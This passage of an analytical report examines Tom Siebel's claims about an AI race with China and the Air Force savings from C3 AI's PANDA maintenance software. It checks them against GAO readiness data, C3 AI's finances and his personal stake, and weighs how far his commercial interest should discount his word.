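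Ten months earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had found that the armed services generally lacked the metrics to do so. *Military Readiness* (2022) reported that the services had begun trials of predictive maintenance but did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts. Officials gave examples of improvements but acknowledged that these came from limited experience. GAO was reviewing predictive maintenance in general, not C3 AI's product, and the Air Force may have learned more by the time Siebel spoke. But it would be hard to save billions a year with forecasts that mechanics did not regularly act on.

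The size of the orders is another reason for doubt. If the Air Force were saving even $2 billion a year from software that costs it about $20 million, its return would be a hundred times what it paid C3 AI. Budgets, poor data and slow procurement could all hold back a useful program, but with a return like that, it would be strange for the Air Force to leave most of the contract unused for long.

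One chapter of GAO's review is headed "Predictive Maintenance Can Work, but Military Services Lack Performance Evaluation". Army and Navy officials told the auditors that predictive maintenance may have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, though GAO did not link either example to C3 AI. Defense News described everyday obstacles in *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more* (2022): units had trouble ordering a part before the old one broke, and rank-and-file maintainers remained unconvinced.

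### Why are fewer aircraft ready to fly?

If PANDA had made a quarter more of the whole fleet available, the Air Force's readiness figures should have risen. The usual measure is the mission-capable rate, which GAO defines as the percentage of total time when an aircraft can fly and perform at least one mission. *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years* (Tirpak 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the average fell from 71.24 percent in fiscal 2022 to 69.92 percent in 2023 and 67.15 percent in 2024. The 2024 rate was the lowest in at least a decade.

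Later figures are less complete. An analyst quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025) expected rates to fall again in 2025. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* that only 25 percent of the F-35 fleet was fully mission capable that year. That is a stricter measure, because a fully capable aircraft must be able to perform all its missions rather than one. The F-35 figure is also a poor test of PANDA, because although C3 AI did early work on the F-35, the aircraft it named in 2025 as examples of PANDA's coverage were a bomber, a tanker and three transports.

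The fleet's average rate has fallen, so there has been no visible fleet-wide improvement of 25 percent. Such a gain would raise the rate from 67 percent to about 84 percent, above the 80 percent goal that the Pentagon set for three fighter types in 2018 and never met. But the decline does not show that PANDA fails, because the rate depends on many things that the software cannot change.

Tirpak tied the 2024 decline to inadequate funding for spares and maintenance, and a correct alert is of little use if the replacement part isn't in stock. GAO pointed to an aging fleet, two decades of constant deployments and competition with private employers for depot workers. In *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*, the Congressional Budget Office projected that fighters would become less available between 2026 and 2040, even though they would be younger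 on average than in 2025, because more of them would be F-35s, which are harder to maintain.

The average also gives every type of aircraft equal weight, so a troubled fleet of 20 bombers counts as much as several hundred fighters. C3 AI said in 2025 that PANDA was monitoring components on "hundreds of aircraft", but the Air Force has thousands, so PANDA could be doing well on those aircraft while the average fell.

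Low readiness is not new either. Everstine reports in *U.S. Military Services Confront Worsening Aircraft Readiness Rates* that only one type of US military aircraft, an old Air Force helicopter about to be retired, exceeded its mission-capable goals in most years from 2015 to 2024.

The B-1 bomber, one of the aircraft types that use PANDA, was available less than half the time in 2024. If PANDA had already raised its availability by 25 percent, the rate without the software would have been below 40 percent. That is possible for such an old and complicated aircraft, but there is no way to tell from the rate alone.

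A fair test would compare similar aircraft with and without PANDA over the same period, or compare each type before and after it joined the system. The Air Force would need to count unscheduled repairs per flight hour, failures that came without an alert, and removed parts that turned out to be healthy. The Navy already tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour on selected weapon systems.

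In 2022, GAO recommended that the Air Force set specific metrics for predictive maintenance and regularly report the results. The Air Force agreed and expected to finish the metrics by December 2025 and the reporting procedures by June 2026. In January 2026, GAO still listed both recommendations as open and had received no update.

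## How far do C3 AI's interests bear on his argument?

Siebel has a large personal stake in C3 AI, a shrinking company that is counting on federal customers to help it grow again. That is a good reason to discount claims he asks people to take on trust, but it does not refute the parts of his argument that others can check. Some of what he has said and done is also hard to explain as salesmanship.

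### How much of C3 AI's money comes from the government?

C3 AI's revenue fell 35.7 percent to $250.3 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on April 30, 2026, and the company lost $470.4 million. Siebel called the year "a failure of execution" in *Letter to Shareholders*, which opens the company's annual report. Revenue has since leveled off at a little over $50 million a quarter. In the quarter to October it was still about 29 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code business* (2026). But C3 AI had $651.1 million in cash and securities at the end of July, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), so it is not about to run out of money.

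The annual report breaks revenue down by region, with 89 percent from the United States, but not by type of customer, so the share from federal, defense and aerospace customers is unclear. The figures that C3 AI and journalists use measure other things. In 2024, Runtime's interviewer told Siebel that over half of his customers were in government or "defense-adjacent industries". That figure included state and local governments, and it counted customers rather than revenue, so a six-month trial would count the same as a contract worth tens of millions.

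C3 AI reports its federal growth in bookings, the value of the contracts it signs in a period. Bookings become revenue only as the company delivers the work, often over several years. Federal bookings rose 89 percent from a year earlier in the quarter to October 2025 (C3 AI, 2025) and 138 percent in the quarter to July 2026 (StockStory, *AI Q2 Deep Dive*, 2026). Without dollar amounts, the federal share is hard to judge from these rates, because a small business can double and still be small. Total revenue fell by about a quarter over the year to July, so federal growth did not make up for losses elsewhere. C3 AI also said it closed 22 agreements that quarter. It named nine, including four with federal bodies, but gave no prices.

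C3 AI's disclosure about large customers is more useful. Its biggest customer in fiscal 2026, which it did not name, provided 14 percent of revenue, or about $35 million, so the Air Force's direct payments cannot have exceeded that. The Air Force has committed an average of roughly $20 million a year since 2019, which would be 8 percent of revenue. The limit for all federal customers is harder to determine because C3 AI groups related customers under their "ultimate parent". Direct federal sales were at most 14 percent of revenue if it treats the whole US government as one parent, but could be much higher if it treats each department or service as a separate customer.

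### What would the Air Force contract be worth?

If the Air Force spent all of the $350 million it added to the contract ceiling, C3 AI would receive about $80 million a year until October 2029. In September the company forecast revenue of $210 million to $240 million for the current fiscal year, with a midpoint of $225 million. It withdrew that forecast on December 2, so the table also compares the Air Force money with last year's actual revenue.

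| Air Force spending per year | Share of the withdrawn $225 million forecast | Share of fiscal 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| About $20 million, the average so far | 9% | 8% |
| About $80 million, if it spends the whole increase | 36% | 32% |

C3 AI is not guaranteed the larger amount. It warns investors that government customers may have the right to end contracts for their own convenience and often sign up for one year at a time. Some can cancel if their funding runs out, although the company says none has done so for that reason.

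Going from $20 million to $80 million would still add $60 million a year, about a quarter of last year's revenue, but it would not make C3 AI profitable. The withdrawn forecast included an operating loss of at least $123 million, even without counting stock-based pay and some other costs. With the same costs left out, C3 AI keeps only about half of each dollar of revenue after paying to deliver its software.

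### Siebel's own stake

C3 AI's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry 50. In June 2026, Siebel and related entities held 14.9 percent of Class A and 87.8 percent of Class B. This gave them 49.6 percent of the votes, and no other shareholder could easily outvote him. The Class B shares convert to Class A shares six months after he dies, becomes incapacitated or stops working for the company in any role, including as a director, or in December 2040 at the latest.

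Those percentages come to nearly 26 million shares, or about a sixth of the company. On December 3, the day after C3 AI withdrew its forecast, its stock fell from $10.97 to $7.19, EconoTimes reported. At the lower price, that many shares would be worth about $185 million, down from about $280 million a day earlier. The real value may be lower because such filings also count shares that a person only has an option to buy.

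The Air Force contract could matter to him on that scale. Investors were valuing C3 AI at about five times its forecast revenue after the fall. At the same multiple, an extra $60 million a year in revenue would add roughly $300 million to the company's value and $50 million to Siebel's holding. That may not change his life, since he sold his previous company for nearly $6 billion. But money is probably not his only motive. He came back as chief executive in May 2026 to rescue a company he founded, and he told shareholders that everything it does serves one measure, "the value of your stock".

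### Links with officials

By his own account, Siebel has good access to the people who buy military software. He told Runtime that the under secretary who wanted C3 AI to build a promotion system was someone "with whom we're quite close". His directorship at Hoover, where Condoleezza Rice interviewed him, is another link.

In September 2025 C3 AI hired Stephen Ehikian as chief executive. Earlier that year he had been acting head of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. In December he called the federal market "a large growth vector" for C3 AI and sat with senior Pentagon figures on the Reagan forum's panel about AI and China. He became C3 AI's president when Siebel returned.

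The company also sells through firms with their own government connections. It markets jointly with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to defense and intelligence agencies, and the two have closed several deals with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Another partner, Cathexis, helps C3 AI sell to the intelligence agencies.

Many government suppliers do the same things, and none of these links shows that an official gave C3 AI work it did not deserve, but they help explain where some of Siebel's claims come from. His figure of $70 billion for Chinese AI spending probably came from an Air Force general. He sells to people whose job is to worry about China, and he seems to repeat some of what they tell him. A person in that position can become more convinced of such claims without hearing much independent evidence.

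### Is it a sales pitch?

The timing is suspicious, because Siebel repeatedly called the contest a war in 2019 and 2020, while C3 AI was winning its main Air Force agreement and preparing to go public. He also wanted the Biden administration to put more resources into military and intelligence AI, which C3 AI sells.

C3 AI treats Siebel's public appearances as part of its marketing. The marketing section of its annual report describes him as a "recognized technology thought leader" and lists outlets that often interview him, including CNBC, Yahoo Finance and *Fortune*. He told all three that the United States was at war with China over AI. The company cut its advertising spending from $18.3 million in fiscal 2025 to $0.1 million in fiscal 2026, so free publicity is now more valuable to it.

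In 2024, Siebel told Runtime that C3 AI had so many government customers because officials were concerned about China. So he believes that fear of China brings the company customers, and he encourages that fear in public. His explanation may well be accurate, and he gave it openly.

### Does he mean it?

The best evidence that Siebel believes his argument is that, by his account, he turned away Chinese delegations between 2011 and 2014, before he had any military sales to protect.

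C3 AI's accounts are consistent with this, but they don't prove it. The whole Asia-Pacific region brought in about $0.7 million in fiscal 2026, or 0.3 percent of revenue, after $0.3 million in fiscal 2025 and $3.6 million in fiscal 2024. C3 AI therefore has next to no Chinese business now. But the figures don't cover 2011 to 2014, and they don't show whether C3 AI refused Chinese customers or never had any to refuse, since its sales were low across the whole region, including Japan and Australia.

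The refusals could have been expensive. C3 AI was then a small seller of energy software, and it signed only about $83 million in contracts in all its years as an energy company, which ended around 2016. China has some of the world's largest power companies, and one big contract there might have transformed the business. But Siebel has also cited intellectual property theft as a reason to stay out of China, and a contract would have been worth much less if the customer had copied the software. The refusals probably helped him later, because a supplier to the Chinese government would have found it much harder to win the Pentagon's trust.

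It is also hard to say how much business he gave up by declining the two American requests. The promotion system would probably have been a substantial sale. The value of the extremist request is harder to estimate because, by his account, the conversation never got far. C3 AI kept selling to the Pentagon afterwards, so he seems to have lost two possible projects rather than a major customer.

Siebel has made fewer recorded statements about war with China since 2020, even though federal sales have become more important to the company's plans. StockStory reported in September that he saw federal contracts as an anchor for near-term growth. If he had warned about China only to sell software, he would have had good reason to continue. But his illness in 2025 could also explain the decline, as could the fact that by then Ehikian was running the company and representing it in public.

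Siebel also says things a salesman would leave out. In 2020 he predicted that the Chinese government would collapse under its own weight, which makes the danger sound less urgent. He also said an American AI effort need not depend on federal money. He told Runtime that he was "supposed to be singing the praises of AI", then described its downside as "really dark" and talked about software that predicts who will become a criminal.

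Siebel probably believes most of what he says about China. But many people sincerely believe things that are good for their business, and they can still be wrong.

### How much should his interest count?

A person's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence for it, but still evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral expert would raise the alarm about China 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. A listener who thought the danger as likely as not should be about 89 percent confident that it is real after hearing the alarm. Now suppose a seller of military software would raise the alarm 95 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. After hearing it from the seller instead, the same listener should be only about 61 percent confident.

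This applies when the listener is relying on the speaker's word. If the speaker gives evidence that others can examine, they can judge it and disregard who supplied it. It is a mistake to reject a sound argument because the person making it will profit, and doing so would rule out most of what engineers and doctors say about their own work.

Siebel told Runtime that AI executives who ask Congress to regulate them were "just lying through their teeth", because they knew that nobody could inspect so many algorithms. He may be right, but he has also asked for regulation, so his appeals deserve the same scrutiny.

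In his 1961 farewell address, President Dwight Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence" by the military-industrial complex. He was describing a system, not accusing particular executives, and his worry also applies to technology companies that invoke China. But people who take a threat seriously are likely to work on it, so a defense supplier's alarm may be the reason for the business rather than a result of it. In Siebel's case, that explanation depends heavily on the Chinese refusals, because all his known public statements about a war with China came after he started selling to the Pentagon.

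Others can check Siebel's figures for Chinese spending on AI research, which look several times too high for government research. That finding doesn't depend on his shareholding in C3 AI. But he has also overstated what is known about Chinese military spending and how much money C3 AI's software saves the Air Force, and all three errors made the company's products look more necessary or more effective. This pattern is a reason to be more careful with his claims that nobody else can check.

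The story of the Chinese delegations is one of those, and his interest matters most here. The story appeared in 2019, when C3 AI was seeking a much larger role at the Air Force, and it would have appealed to Pentagon buyers whether or not it was true. It may well be true, but it needs support from someone else, such as a former employee who attended the meetings, before it can be strong evidence of his motives.

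Nobody can yet check Siebel's forecast that the leader in AI will dominate the world, so people have to judge it by his reasons and his record. Putin's remark is weak support for it, and Siebel's record is mixed at best. But his failed prediction of a Chinese collapse did nothing to help his sales, so commercial bias cannot explain all his mistakes. The forecast about domination would be just as poorly supported if he had nothing to sell.
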